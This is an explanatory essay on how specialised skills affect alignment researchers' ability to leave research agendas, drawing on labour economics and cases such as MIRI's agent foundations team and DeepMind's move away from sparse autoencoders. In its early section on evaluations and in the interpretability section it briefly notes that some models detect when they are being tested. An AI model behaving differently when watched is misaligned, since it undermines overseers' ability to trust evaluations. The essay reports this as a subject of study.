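# Specialized skills and the exit options of alignment researchers

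## Research agendas, their employers and the cost of leaving

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes the aim as making systems operate according to human goals, without unintended or harmful behavior. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) define alignment as fitting a system to intended behavior, goals and values, and add that current work tends to concentrate on behavior. Researchers disagree about which part of the problem matters most, and they have divided into research agendas, which are sustained lines of work that each share a set of assumptions about what the problem is and how to approach it.

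Someone who spends years on one agenda develops skills that other agendas may not need. If the agenda loses its funding or turns out to be mistaken, that person has more to lose than a colleague with widely useful skills, and so has a personal stake in the agenda's survival. The size of the stake depends on what the person knows, who else would pay for it, and what kind of move they are considering.

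### The main kinds of research

Interpretability is research on how the computation inside a trained AI model produces its behavior. Researchers try to break that computation into parts, work out what each part does, and then change a part to check that the behavior changes as they predicted. Anthropic uses such methods on its Claude models to detect unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning.

Model evaluations test what a system can do or tends to do. Casper and Mindermann describe a popular benchmark that measures how reliably a model completes software tasks that take human professionals seconds, minutes or hours. But laboratory results translate poorly to real use, and some recent models can detect when they are being tested.

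Human raters can reward good answers only when they can recognize them. In *Learning Theory*, UK AISI uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behavior when they can't. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

Learning theorists study why training produces one model rather than another. Training examples determine a model's behavior only on similar inputs, and infinitely many functions fit the same data but differ on other inputs. Theorists want to know which of these functions a given training process will produce, and to predict where a model that behaved well in training will stop doing so.

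Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goal-directed agents are and when people can trust them. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen points out that AI designers, unlike most engineers, cannot reason precisely about situations they have never observed. Gillen's team works on what concepts are, on trust, and on better foundations for game theory.

These communities differ a lot in size. The annual survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) lists 44 outputs for a single interpretability technique, sparse coding, and 34 for tests of model capabilities, compared with ten for agent foundations and six for debate. The lists are partial, and the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, but a gap that wide probably reflects how many other groups could use a given specialist.

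### Who employs alignment researchers

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have safety teams of their own. In late 2025 MATS, a mentorship program for new safety researchers, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field, and reported two separate tracks inside these companies. Research staff try out new safety ideas. Implementation staff build the successful ones into products, where a fix for harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or at following instructions. According to MATS, nobody can study implementation work outside a lab, and labs fill those posts largely with engineers who already know the company's systems. (These are impressions from interviews, not counts.)

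In an earlier round of 31 interviews for MATS in 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues heard that academics especially value work connecting today's language models to the older literature on AI. This differs slightly from the focus at frontier labs and most small nonprofits, which study the current type of model itself.

Governments employ alignment researchers too. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute's purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The institute also leads a grant fund, the Alignment Project, which offers up to £1 million per project and sometimes more. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round, of which fewer than one in thirteen succeeded. Many of the winners have another discipline to fall back on when their grants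 run out, as the economists at Yale and MIT do.

Independent researchers who live on grants lack this protection. Funders told yams and colleagues that they preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new agendas. An independent researcher with an unusual agenda may therefore have very few possible funders.

Nonprofits vary most, and the main difference for a researcher's prospects is how many agendas each one runs. A single-agenda organization is a research group whose staff, funding and identity rest on one research agenda. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a clear example. It describes its current work as theoretical research on formal explanations of how neural networks behave. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls this "a specific and falsifiable technical bet" and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI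 makes the staff's labor obsolete. The director also sees a significant probability that, if the bet fails, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Recruits are rarely told this plainly when their expertise might lose its purpose.

According to yams and colleagues, most small labs exist to pursue one founder's concrete vision and have little demand for other people with visions of their own.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley, contrasts itself in *What's New at FAR.AI* with labs that bet on a single research direction. It says that it pursues "a diverse portfolio of projects", which at that time covered robustness, value alignment and model evaluation. The organization is promoting itself here, but its portfolio has in fact changed, and it now puts much of its effort into security testing and detecting deception by AI systems. Staff have therefore had new topics to move to without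 looking for a new job.

However, a portfolio protects a researcher only as far as they can move within it. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026, plans to run many theoretical and experimental bets in parallel and to reach 40 to 80 staff within two years. But it gives each research director substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring in one area, so a mathematician who joins one division might find another about as hard to enter as a separate organization. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, all the divisions also depend at first on that one philanthropic funder, and $52 million of the grant is conditional on hiring success and computing needs.

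### Skills, outside options and lock-in

Take a bookkeeper at a lumber yard. She knows double-entry accounting, which is a general skill, worth as much to many other employers as to her present one. She also knows the yard's homemade stock software and which contractors pay late. That knowledge is a specific skill, worth more to the yard than anywhere else. (The economist Gary Becker built the standard model of training on this distinction.)

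Suppose the yard pays her $60,000 a year and the best job she could get elsewhere pays $50,000. The other job is her outside option, the best alternative available to someone who leaves, counting the work and its mission as well as the pay. Moving would also carry a one-time switching cost, perhaps $8,000 for two months of job hunting and a course in standard software. For a researcher, the switching cost would include lost output, lost reputation and legal barriers such as visa rules.

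Now suppose the yard is in decline, and she stays only because of what she would lose by leaving. Lock-in in research likewise means continuing an agenda because of what one would lose by leaving it, when its prospects alone would not justify continuing.

The bookkeeper's specific skill ties her to one employer, while a researcher's may tie them to a research agenda, which one employer or several may support. Researchers can also join a group with mostly general skills and learn the specific ones on the job. Timaeus, for example, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of how models learn) to alignment, told applicants in spring 2026 that they did not need to know the theory in depth. After three years in such a job, the gap between it and the outside option may be much wider than it was on the first day.

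### Sunk costs and real future losses

Specific skills can give people a sound reason to stay with a failing project for a long time. Observers often blame such behavior on the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of treating unrecoverable money and years as a reason to carry on.

Suppose the bookkeeper expects to work *T* more years. Staying is worth *s* a year to her and the outside option *o* a year. The switching cost is *C*, and *K* is what she has already spent learning the yard's software. Then:

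- the value of staying is *T* × *s* − *K*
- the value of leaving is *T* × *o* − *C* − *K*

*K* appears in both lines and cancels, so she does better by staying whenever *T* × (*s* − *o*) + *C* is greater than zero. Over five years, she would gain 5 × $10,000 + $8,000 = $58,000 by staying. She is right to stay to avoid losing that money, but the four years she spent learning the software are not a separate reason to stay, since they matter only through what they let her earn from now on.

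Leaders of a research group can ignore sunk costs in this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the main home of agent foundations, began a new research push in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the push had "largely failed", because neither he nor the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. After three years of work on the push, MIRI began looking for more promising plans. But the people who decide to drop an agenda are not always the ones whose skills lose value when it ends.

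A researcher's interests can also differ from the field's. For example, a specialist might produce 3 units of useful progress a year on the present agenda, or 5 units a year on another after a first year of retraining that yields nothing. Over five years, staying would produce 15 units and moving would produce 20, so moving is better for the field. But the specialist would publish nothing for a year and lose seniority, and perhaps salary. If those losses matter more to the specialist than 5 extra units of progress, it is rational to stay, even though the field makes less progress as a result.

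A researcher who cares a lot about the mission will feel more of the field's gain as their own, which narrows the conflict. The time horizon also matters. Over three years the same move gains the field only 1 unit (10 against 9), and over two years the field loses 1 (5 against 6). Such short horizons are relevant in alignment because many people there expect very powerful AI soon. Resolution, for example, talks about affecting frontier systems within two or three years. On horizons that short, a specialist who refuses to retrain may be serving the field well.

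It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a researcher stays because leaving would mean a real future loss or because of the years already spent. The researcher's response to an offer of paid retraining is one clue. Retraining reduces the future loss but doesn't change the years already spent, so the offer should sway someone who stays for the first reason.

### Three kinds of move

A researcher can change employer and keep the same agenda, but how hard this is depends mostly on whether another employer wants that agenda. This can be uncertain, as it was in agent foundations. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. In August, Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* having been out of a job for over a month with no funding secured. The decision that ended the team had taken up much of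 Demski's research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications took up more afterwards. In 2026, roughly two years after the team left MIRI, Demski and another former member, Scott Garrabrant, joined Gillen's new team at Resolution, which continues research in the spirit of the old one.

Geoffrey Irving, who leads the new nonprofit Resolution and has worked on debate and other oversight methods, could change employers more easily. Irving left DeepMind for UK AISI, then left UK AISI to start Resolution, giving family reasons in *Reflections on AISI*. A lab, a government and a philanthropic funder were all willing to pay for Irving's expertise.

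A researcher who changes agenda but stays with the same employer keeps their salary, colleagues and visa, and loses only the part of their knowledge that the new work does not use. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind turned to practical safety problems on today's models, with tasks that let the team check whether a method works. The *Shallow review* contrasts this approach with attempts to reverse-engineer a model completely. The change was small, since the team still studies the insides of models.

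MIRI attempted a much larger change of work. By 2024 it had shifted its main effort to persuading policymakers and the public to halt frontier AI development, and a reader commenting on the change asked whether staff recruited for technical knowledge could do work that needs quite different skills. The agent foundations researchers left instead of moving to the new work. Large companies have more places to put people. When OpenAI closed a seven-person team, all seven went to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team's job was to promote the company's mission, however, and its members may have had less specialized knowledge to lose than a research group would.

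Researchers who leave the field give up their employer, agenda and mission together, and how much they lose depends largely on their general skills. According to yams and colleagues, almost all of the fast experimenters whom most safety groups want to hire had first proved themselves elsewhere, often as engineers in industry or academia. They therefore have somewhere to return to. Leaving is harder for people who work mainly on concepts and threat models. The same interviewers think that by far the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a lot of time doing it, and few employers outside the field are likely to pay for the resulting skill. Some researchers also gave up a good outside option when they joined. Daniel Murfet, a co-founder of Resolution, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, and tenured posts are hard to regain.

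## How economists measure whether a skill can move

A researcher's outside option is often hard to observe. Economists usually infer what workers could get elsewhere by looking at who pays for their training and what happens to their pay when a job ends. Both approaches start from Gary Becker's model of training.

### Who pays for training

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, began with general skills. Suppose a hospital teaches a young doctor skills that are useful at any hospital. The doctor could then earn the full value of those skills elsewhere, so the hospital has to match that wage or lose the doctor. Either way it gets no return on the training, so in a competitive market it won't pay for it. Earlier economists had concluded from this that firms would train too little. Becker pointed out that the doctor gets the return and so has good reason to pay, usually by accepting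 a low wage during training.

Becker used the US military as his example of an employer that paid for transferable training anyway. It trained pilots and mechanics largely at its own expense, then offered them less than civilian firms did. People with the most marketable skills were the least likely to re-enlist, and well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

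A specific skill does not raise the worker's pay elsewhere. In Becker's account, the employer and the worker split the cost of training in such a skill, and each pays the same share of the cost as it collects of the return. If the employer paid the whole cost and kept the whole return, the worker would earn no more than other firms offer and could quit without losing anything, and the employer would then lose its investment. If the worker paid the whole cost, a dismissal would wipe out the worker's investment. To discourage quitting, the employer raises pay after training above the outside wage. The higher pay attracts more applicants than there are places, so the employer can ask trainees to bear some of the cost.

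Suppose a trained worker produces $140,000 a year for the present employer and would produce $100,000 elsewhere. The $40,000 difference is the quasi-rent, the extra value the worker and employer produce together compared with what they could get apart. If they split it evenly, the wage is $120,000, the outside wage of $100,000 plus half the quasi-rent, and the employer keeps the other $20,000. If the training cost $80,000 and its benefits lasted two years, each side would contribute $40,000, and the trainee would earn $60,000 in the training year instead of $100,000.

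This split makes both the worker and the employer less willing to end the job. The worker would turn down an outside offer of 110. The employer would keep the worker if output fell to 130, because that still exceeds the wage. But the employer would lose money on a colleague with only general skills, who produces 120 and earns 120, as soon as that colleague's output fell. Becker therefore expected specific training to reduce both quits and dismissals.

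Suppose the value of the work here then falls from 140 to 110. The worker is still worth 10 more here than elsewhere, but at a wage of 120 the employer loses 10 a year. If the wage cannot fall, the employer has reason to dismiss the worker, whose pay then drops to 100 elsewhere. If it can fall, an even split of the remaining 10 sets it at 105. The worker then stays, but the job pays only 5 more than the outside option, down from 20. Becker added that an employer who thinks a slump is temporary may keep paying the old wage, since a dismissed worker might take another job and the employer would lose the benefit of the training. If the value here falls below 100 for good, they should part whatever the wage.

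A research group is in a similar position when funders lose interest in its agenda. But it has no sales by which to measure what a researcher's work is worth, and the researcher may value the work far more than the funders do.

Becker also considered skills that are useful to one industry or occupation, such as carpentry or French law. No single firm can count on collecting the return from these skills, so workers tend to pay for them, as they do for general skills. But these workers are less likely than others to leave the industry or country. This is probably the closest match to a research agenda with several employers. If only one organization supports the agenda, its skills are also specific to that employer. Becker made the same point about the isolated company town, where everything a worker learns is specific to the company because there are no other employers.

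### Why employers pay for general skills

Becker's model implies that employers never pay for purely general training, but many seem to. In *Beyond Becker* (1999), Acemoglu and Pischke collected evidence of this, much of it from German apprenticeships, which follow a prescribed curriculum and end in an outside exam. A 1991 German survey estimated that an apprentice cost a firm almost DM 30,000 a year and produced about DM 12,000 of output, for a net cost of roughly DM 18,000. The net cost was about DM 6,000 without the cost of part-time trainers, whom the firms would have employed anyway. Even if apprentices' work was worth twice the survey's figure, firms with 500 or more employees still lost over DM 7,500 a year on each apprentice.

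Some of this can be reconciled with Becker. *Human Capital and Competition* (Stevens, 2013) cites research which found that German apprentices in commercial and trade jobs are paid little enough for firms to profit from employing them. Firms bore a net cost mainly in manufacturing, where the skills are more specific and more apprentices stay on. American temporary-help agencies are harder to reconcile with Becker. Most large ones offered typing and computer training to anyone who wanted it, before the first assignment and with no obligation to stay. Trainees gave up their time, but the agencies paid all the monetary costs.

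American survey data support the same conclusion. In *Dividing the Costs and Returns to General Training*, Loewenstein and Spletzer (1998) used a survey that followed young Americans over many years. They found that employers often paid for general training even when it took place off their premises, and that workers gave up little in wages while it lasted. They also found that general training raised a worker's wage more if a previous employer had paid for it than if the current one had. In a competitive market, it should make no difference which employer paid. The current employer probably keeps part of the return, which the worker can collect only by moving. In *General and Specific Training* (1999), they reported that employers and workers both thought most of what people learned in training was useful elsewhere.

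Acemoglu and Pischke explain the pattern by dropping the assumption of a competitive labor market. Suppose training raises a worker's output from 100 to 140 a year at every firm, but raises the best outside wage only from 80 to 100, because job hunting is slow and other employers cannot easily tell what the worker has learned. In *Investments in General and Specific Skills*, Acemoglu (2024) sets the wage equal to the outside wage plus the worker's share of the gap between output and the outside wage. With an even split, training raises the wage from 90 to 120 and the employer's profit from 10 to 20, so the employer will pay something for it.

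An employer has a reason to train a worker only if the gap between the worker's output and wage widens as the worker becomes more skilled. Acemoglu and Pischke call this a compressed wage structure. If the outside wage instead rose by the full 40, from 80 to 120, the employer would still underpay the worker, but it would earn 10 with or without the training and have no reason to provide it. Minimum wages and unions can also compress wages, as can the need to pay even unproductive workers enough to keep them working hard.

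The trained worker in this example produces 140, earns 120 and could earn 100 elsewhere, just like the worker in Becker's example, but here the skill is completely general. An economist who saw only the wages could not tell the two cases apart, and in both the worker would lose 20 by leaving. An alignment researcher whose best work is unpublished, or hard for outsiders to judge, could be in this position even with widely useful skills.

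Some direct evidence suggests that what other employers can see about a worker affects the worker's pay. According to Acemoglu, German apprentices who leave their firm for military service are on average less able than those who stay, yet they later earn more. Other employers know that these apprentices left to serve, so they do not suspect that the firm wanted to get rid of them.

Becker's prediction about quitting has weaker support. In the research that Stevens reviews, training reduces quitting only slightly, or by an amount that could be due to chance. *Sector-Specific On-the-Job Training*, an American study, found that trained workers stayed longer with the employer who trained them, but the extra time was generally not significantly longer than the training itself. These results do not refute Becker, because his theory predicts that only specific training reduces quitting, and few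 data sets separate it from general training.

### Employer, industry, occupation or task

Economists have also tried to measure how much of a worker's wage depends on staying with the same employer. In *Labor Mobility and Wages*, Mincer and Jovanovic (1979) made a rough early estimate, attributing about half of lifetime wage growth to general experience, a quarter to experience specific to one firm, and a quarter to changing firms.

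The effects of general experience and time with an employer are hard to separate because a person who stays in a job gains both at once. Robert Topel, in a 1991 study that Acemoglu describes, separated them by comparing people who were just starting new jobs. These people had no time with their new employers, so he could estimate the value of general experience from differences in their starting wages. He then subtracted this value from the yearly wage growth of people who stayed in their jobs. He estimated that ten years with one employer raised wages by about 25% beyond the effect of general experience.

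But people don't change jobs at random. If those who stay would have had faster wage growth anywhere, the method wrongly attributes some of the effect of their own ability to the employer. Acemoglu thinks Topel's figure may be too high for this kind of reason. In a 2003 lecture note, *Firm Specific Human Capital*, Autor still described the importance of specific skills for wages as a subject of debate.

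Displaced workers give somewhat cleaner evidence because they didn't choose to leave their jobs. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that these workers' earnings fell sharply and were still well below the old level three years later. However, some of that loss may have little to do with skill and come from losing an unusually well-paid job, such as one with a strong union.

These losses also depend on where the worker goes next. Derek Neal studied displaced workers and argued that much of what looks specific to a firm is really specific to an industry. *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (Lazear, 2003) reports that in Neal's work and a later study by Daniel Parent, the effect of time with a firm disappeared after controlling for industry and occupation. It also cites Kathryn Shaw's finding that experience in an occupation mattered about four times as much as time with an employer.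 Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii likewise attributed much of the specificity to occupations.

Other economists look at tasks, which can recur in jobs with different titles. Robert Gibbons and Michael Waldman developed this idea, as did Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg. Poletaev and Robinson, in *Human capital specificity*, tested something close to it with American data for 1984 to 2000. They used an official dictionary of occupations to score each job on four basic skills, then measured how much any two jobs differed on those skills. Displaced workers' wage losses followed changes in this skill portfolio more closely than changes in the official code for industry or occupation. Workers who switched portfolios typically moved to jobs that used much less skill.

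This suggests that the name of a researcher's agenda is a poor guide to how hard it would be to leave. Two agendas that share little theory may require much the same daily work, in which case moving between them should be easy.

### General skills in an unusual mix

Lazear doubted that people learn enough about any one firm to explain large losses from leaving it. The usual examples, such as knowing whom to ask for what, seem trivial beside everything else a worker knows. Lazear proposed instead that every skill is general and only the mix is specific to a firm. For example, one Silicon Valley start-up sold tax software and needed managers who knew some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many firms want each of these skills, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions.

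With two skills, *A* and *B*, a worker's value to a given employer is

λ × *A* + (1 − λ) × *B*

where λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the employer puts on skill *A*. Take a theorist with 8 units of theory and 2 of engineering, and an engineer with 2 of theory and 8 of engineering. The theorist works for a group that weights theory at 0.9, and the engineer for one that weights it at 0.2. Both consider moving to a lab that weights theory at 0.1.

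- The theorist is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 now and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 at the lab.
- The engineer is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 now and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4 at the lab.

The theorist and the engineer both have ten units of skill, and each unit is useful to some employer. Yet the theorist would lose almost two-thirds of their value by moving, while the engineer would gain a little. The loss equals the difference between the two employers' weights on theory times the difference between the person's two skills. For the theorist, this is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Someone with 5 units of each skill would lose nothing by moving, but would be worth only 5 to the theory group.

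The loss also depends on how many employers there are. If the theorist also had an offer from a group that weights theory at 0.6, they would be worth 5.6 there and lose only 1.8. Lazear therefore expects smaller losses where there are many employers and job hunting is easy, and larger losses in new industries that combine skills in unusual ways. Alignment research is new, and several of its agendas have very few employers.

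People who expect to stay with an employer lose the most when they have to leave, because they have learned the skills that employer needs and neglected others. Lazear simulated this with two skills and firms that each used only one of them. Time with the employer mattered about 0.3 times as much for wages as general experience did among workers with a 30% chance of staying, and about 0.9 times as much among those with a 90% chance.

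In Stevens's model, the number of openings also depends partly on what other workers have learned. When most workers have specific skills, few change jobs, so employers create fewer openings for experienced outsiders. General skills then pay less, and workers have more reason to learn specific ones. This result is theoretical, but a small research field could plausibly settle into the same pattern.

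The formula treats skills as substitutes, so enough engineering can always make up for missing theory. This is often false in research, where someone below some minimum in one skill may be no use at all. The formula also measures how useful someone is, which can differ from their pay. If the lab paid three times as much per unit of value as the theory group, the theorist would earn more at the lab (7.8 against 7.4), even though most of their knowledge would go unused.

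### The decision to leave

The comparison that kept the bookkeeper at the lumber yard applies to any worker, who gains by leaving when

value of staying < outside option − switching cost

with the first two terms, mission included, added up over the remaining years of work. Take the worker who earns 120, and suppose that an offer of 130 a year arrives, that the worker expects three more years of work, and that moving would cost 40. Staying is worth 360 and leaving 390 − 40 = 350, so the worker stays. If the wage here then falls to 105, staying is worth 315 and the worker should go.

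Workers also learn over time how well a job suits them, and Acemoglu's lectures include this learning in the decision to change jobs. Suppose someone starts a job with even odds that it suits them. A suitable job has a 60% chance of a good year, and an unsuitable one has a 30% chance. The chance that the job suits them falls to 36% after one bad year and to about 25% after a second. If moving were free, they would leave after the first bad year, since a new job offers even odds again. If moving is expensive, they might wait for a second bad year or longer.

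In this model, people who move tend to gain from it, because they wait until the old job looks bad enough to make moving worthwhile. Workers who change jobs do get a raise on average. A list of researchers who left an agenda and prospered is therefore weak evidence that researchers lose little by leaving, because the list omits those who stayed because they would have lost too much.

Outsiders can often find out some parts of the inequality, including current pay and advertised salaries elsewhere. They can estimate parts of the switching cost, such as legal fees, months of retraining and, for scientists, the pivot penalty (the fall in a paper's expected impact as its authors move further from their earlier work). The chance that an agenda will survive is usually a guess, although ARC's director has published one. Nobody records most of the offers that people turn down or never seek, so outsiders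 know little about the outside options of those who stay.

The value of the mission is the hardest to measure because both it and the switching cost lead researchers to stay. When a researcher with three years left to work turns down 130 a year to stay at 120, an observer learns only that the mission and the cost of moving together amount to at least 30 for that person. The observer can't tell whether the researcher believes in the agenda or can't afford to leave it.

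## Which alignment skills transfer, from interpretability to agent foundations

The difficulty of leaving an agenda is easier to judge by asking who else would pay for each part of a researcher's daily work than by looking at the agenda's name. That work draws on four kinds of skill: programming and running experiments, mathematics, research judgment (knowing which questions are worth pursuing), and knowledge of the agenda's concepts and tools.

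### Four kinds of work, task by task

An interpretability researcher writes code to record a model's internal activity, trains small classifiers on it, changes parts of it and measures what happens. Much of this is ordinary machine learning. In its job listing *Researcher, Alignment Science*, OpenAI asks for people who can design and run experiments on model training and evaluation, which is close to what interpretability researchers already do. Skill with one particular tool, such as the sparse autoencoder, probably transfers least. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activity as a few features that people can hopefully recognize.

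Evaluation researchers build test tasks, attack models to find failures and analyze the scores. They seem to have the widest choice of employers. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist, Agent Robustness* advertises this kind of work at the company Scale AI for $216,000 to $270,000. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* listing includes adversarial tests of leading models before and after release. Frontier labs fill many posts from inside, but MATS Research heard that they do consider outsiders with expertise in evaluating language models. (A vacancy shows that somebody wants the task done, which is some way short of showing that a given specialist would get the job.)

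Singular learning theory starts from the fact that many different settings of a neural network's parameters can compute the same function. Researchers prove results about the geometry of those settings, then estimate the geometric quantities involved on real networks. The proofs use algebraic geometry and statistics, which universities teach and hire for, while the estimates need machine learning engineering. Few employers are likely to want both sets of skills in one person.

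Abram Demski's mentor page at MATS, *Abram Demski*, has an unusually clear list of skills for agent foundations. Fellows must be able to read and write mathematical proofs and have some fluency in probability and expected utility theory, all of which are general skills. Demski would also like them to know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning its situation. Logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, is a less important extra. Hardly any employer outside this research agenda needs either theory.

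Demski adds that a fellow's fit is roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A generalist with 5 units of each would therefore fit better than a mathematician with 8 units of mathematics and 2 of philosophy, by 25 to 16. A mathematics department that counted only mathematics would prefer the mathematician, by 8 to 5, and a philosophy department would likewise prefer someone with 8 units of philosophy to the generalist. The people who suit agent foundations best may therefore look ordinary to everyone else. An unusual mix of general skills has the same effect in Lazear's model, although his formula adds the skills instead of multiplying them.

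The table lists the main tasks and who else might pay for them. E marks evidence (a job listing, an interview finding or a job move somebody has made), and I marks an inference from the nature of the task.

| Layer of skill | Interpretability | Model evaluation | Singular learning theory | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and experiments | Probing models and changing their internals: frontier labs (E), other machine learning employers (I) | Building tests and attacking models: frontier labs, Scale AI, FAR.AI (E) | Estimating the theory's quantities on real networks: Resolution (E), other machine learning employers (I) | Little of this in the core work, so little to sell (I) |
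| Mathematics | Linear algebra and statistics: most machine learning employers (I) | Statistics of test scores: many industries (I) | Algebraic geometry and probability: Resolution (E), universities (I) | Proofs, probability and decision theory: Resolution (E), universities (I) |
| Research judgment | Choosing which behavior to explain: other safety groups (E), few outside the field (I) | Choosing which dangers to test for: other safety groups (E), governments (I) | Choosing theorems that bear on real networks: Resolution (E) | Choosing definitions and assumptions: Resolution (E), philosophy departments (I) |
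| The agenda's own concepts and tools | Sparse autoencoders: social and health scientists (I) | Particular benchmarks and known failures: AI developers, until the tests go out of date (I) | The theory itself: Resolution (E), few others (I) | Updateless decision theory and logical induction: Resolution (E), few others (I) |

For both theoretical agendas, every entry marked E names the same employer, and that employer did not exist before 2026.

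### What hiring managers want

MATS has twice asked employers what kinds of people they need. After the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Connectors use theory to decide which experiments matter, and often start their own research agendas. Amplifiers understand the research but mainly manage people and projects. Safety teams at frontier labs and groups with fewer than ten staff put Iterators first, while groups of 10 to 30 wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators. Few employers showed much interest in Connectors, though most would make an exception for someone with a strong record of influential ideas. In a reply to a reader, a contributor to the report recalled that many interviewees wanted about 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

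MATS also believed there were few openings for theorists whose work was not about the current kind of AI. MIRI's agent foundations researchers entered that job market the same summer.

Some readers doubted this account. MATS had mostly interviewed people at existing organizations, and one reader compared asking them about Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that managers were the team's most important hires at the time, and that one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible without research engineers. The contributor replied that each manager allows a team to add five to ten more Iterators, so a team can need managers most urgently but still need more Iterators than managers.

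In MATS's 23 interviews in late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators, but a majority of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. MATS told a reader that labs already want Iterators who are also partly Connectors, or who at least have extremely good research judgment. If these employers are right, the skills most in demand today will soon lose some of their advantage.

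A general rise in demand for Connectors would not help all of them. In 2024 yams and colleagues heard that even a highly respected Connector may not suit a group whose leaders disagree with that person's ideas. Research questions that are good under one theory of AI risk may seem poorly chosen to people who reject that theory.

Research judgment is also hard to show to strangers. The employers in the later interviews relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's word, ahead of publications. They often found three-month fellowships too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. So a researcher may have a skill that is useful across the field but be able to sell it only to the few people who have watched them work, much like the trained worker in Acemoglu and Pischke's model.

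Neither round of interviews is good evidence about numbers. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and it trains people for the jobs in question. The 2024 interviewees also disagreed about what the field would need in the future. When a reader of the later report asked how well the earlier one had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically checked. Employers expect a shift toward Connectors, but nobody has checked how accurate their past forecasts were.

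### Dropping a tool at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those they had trained their detectors on. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that need little compute and work directly on a model's internal activity. Partly because of this result, the team cut back its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

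Other tests led to the same conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the tool for jobs such as spotting poor-quality data. It looked promising at first, but they then got similar results with simpler methods. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team co-wrote the paper.

Expertise in sparse autoencoders lost some of its value. But interpretability researchers already knew how to use the method that outperformed them, and most of their other skills kept their value. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, when the team broadened its work to practical safety problems, it chose them partly because it had a comparative advantage in solving them. Much of this work falls outside interpretability as the team used to practice it, but the team still considers it the natural way for interpretability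 researchers to have an impact.

The new approach does make mastering complicated tools less valuable. Google DeepMind advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering (pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and to design new ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model detects that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

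Sparse autoencoders may yet find other users. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that the tool may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that it is especially good at discovering unknown ones. They propose uses in social and health science, though it is too early to say whether anyone will hire specialists for this work.

The DeepMind case probably makes such a change look easier than it usually is. The account comes from people who led the change and kept their jobs, at a company with plenty of other models and problems to work on. A small nonprofit built around sparse autoencoders might have had to close.

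### The end of MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI had no closely related work for its agent foundations researchers. It focused on agent foundations from 2013, prioritized engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, and then supported agent foundations on a smaller scale. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and championed the team, but as AI advanced, both became more pessimistic about such research producing significant results in time.

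MIRI considered two alternatives to parting with its agent foundations team in June 2024. It could have given the researchers a different focus or become their fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that provides the legal home for a project with its own restricted funds. The leaders rejected both. In a comment under the announcement, someone apparently on the staff explained that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but added that they were personally still glad the research existed.

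At least one person involved in MIRI's planning argued, in a dissenting note in the post explaining its turn to policy and communications, that research was the institute's greater comparative advantage in the longer run. They proposed using the team's agent foundations experience to produce theoretical frameworks that could support regulation. The researchers continued with their old questions instead.

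One outsider drafted an open letter against the split, but after talking to the team decided that the researchers would be better off somewhere that believed in their work. This person was helping them find a new fiscal sponsor and expected to succeed for most of them as individuals. But the team had left without agreeing on a leadership structure or an agenda. Researchers who share a specialized vocabulary can still want to work on different things, which makes it harder to market their skills as a group.

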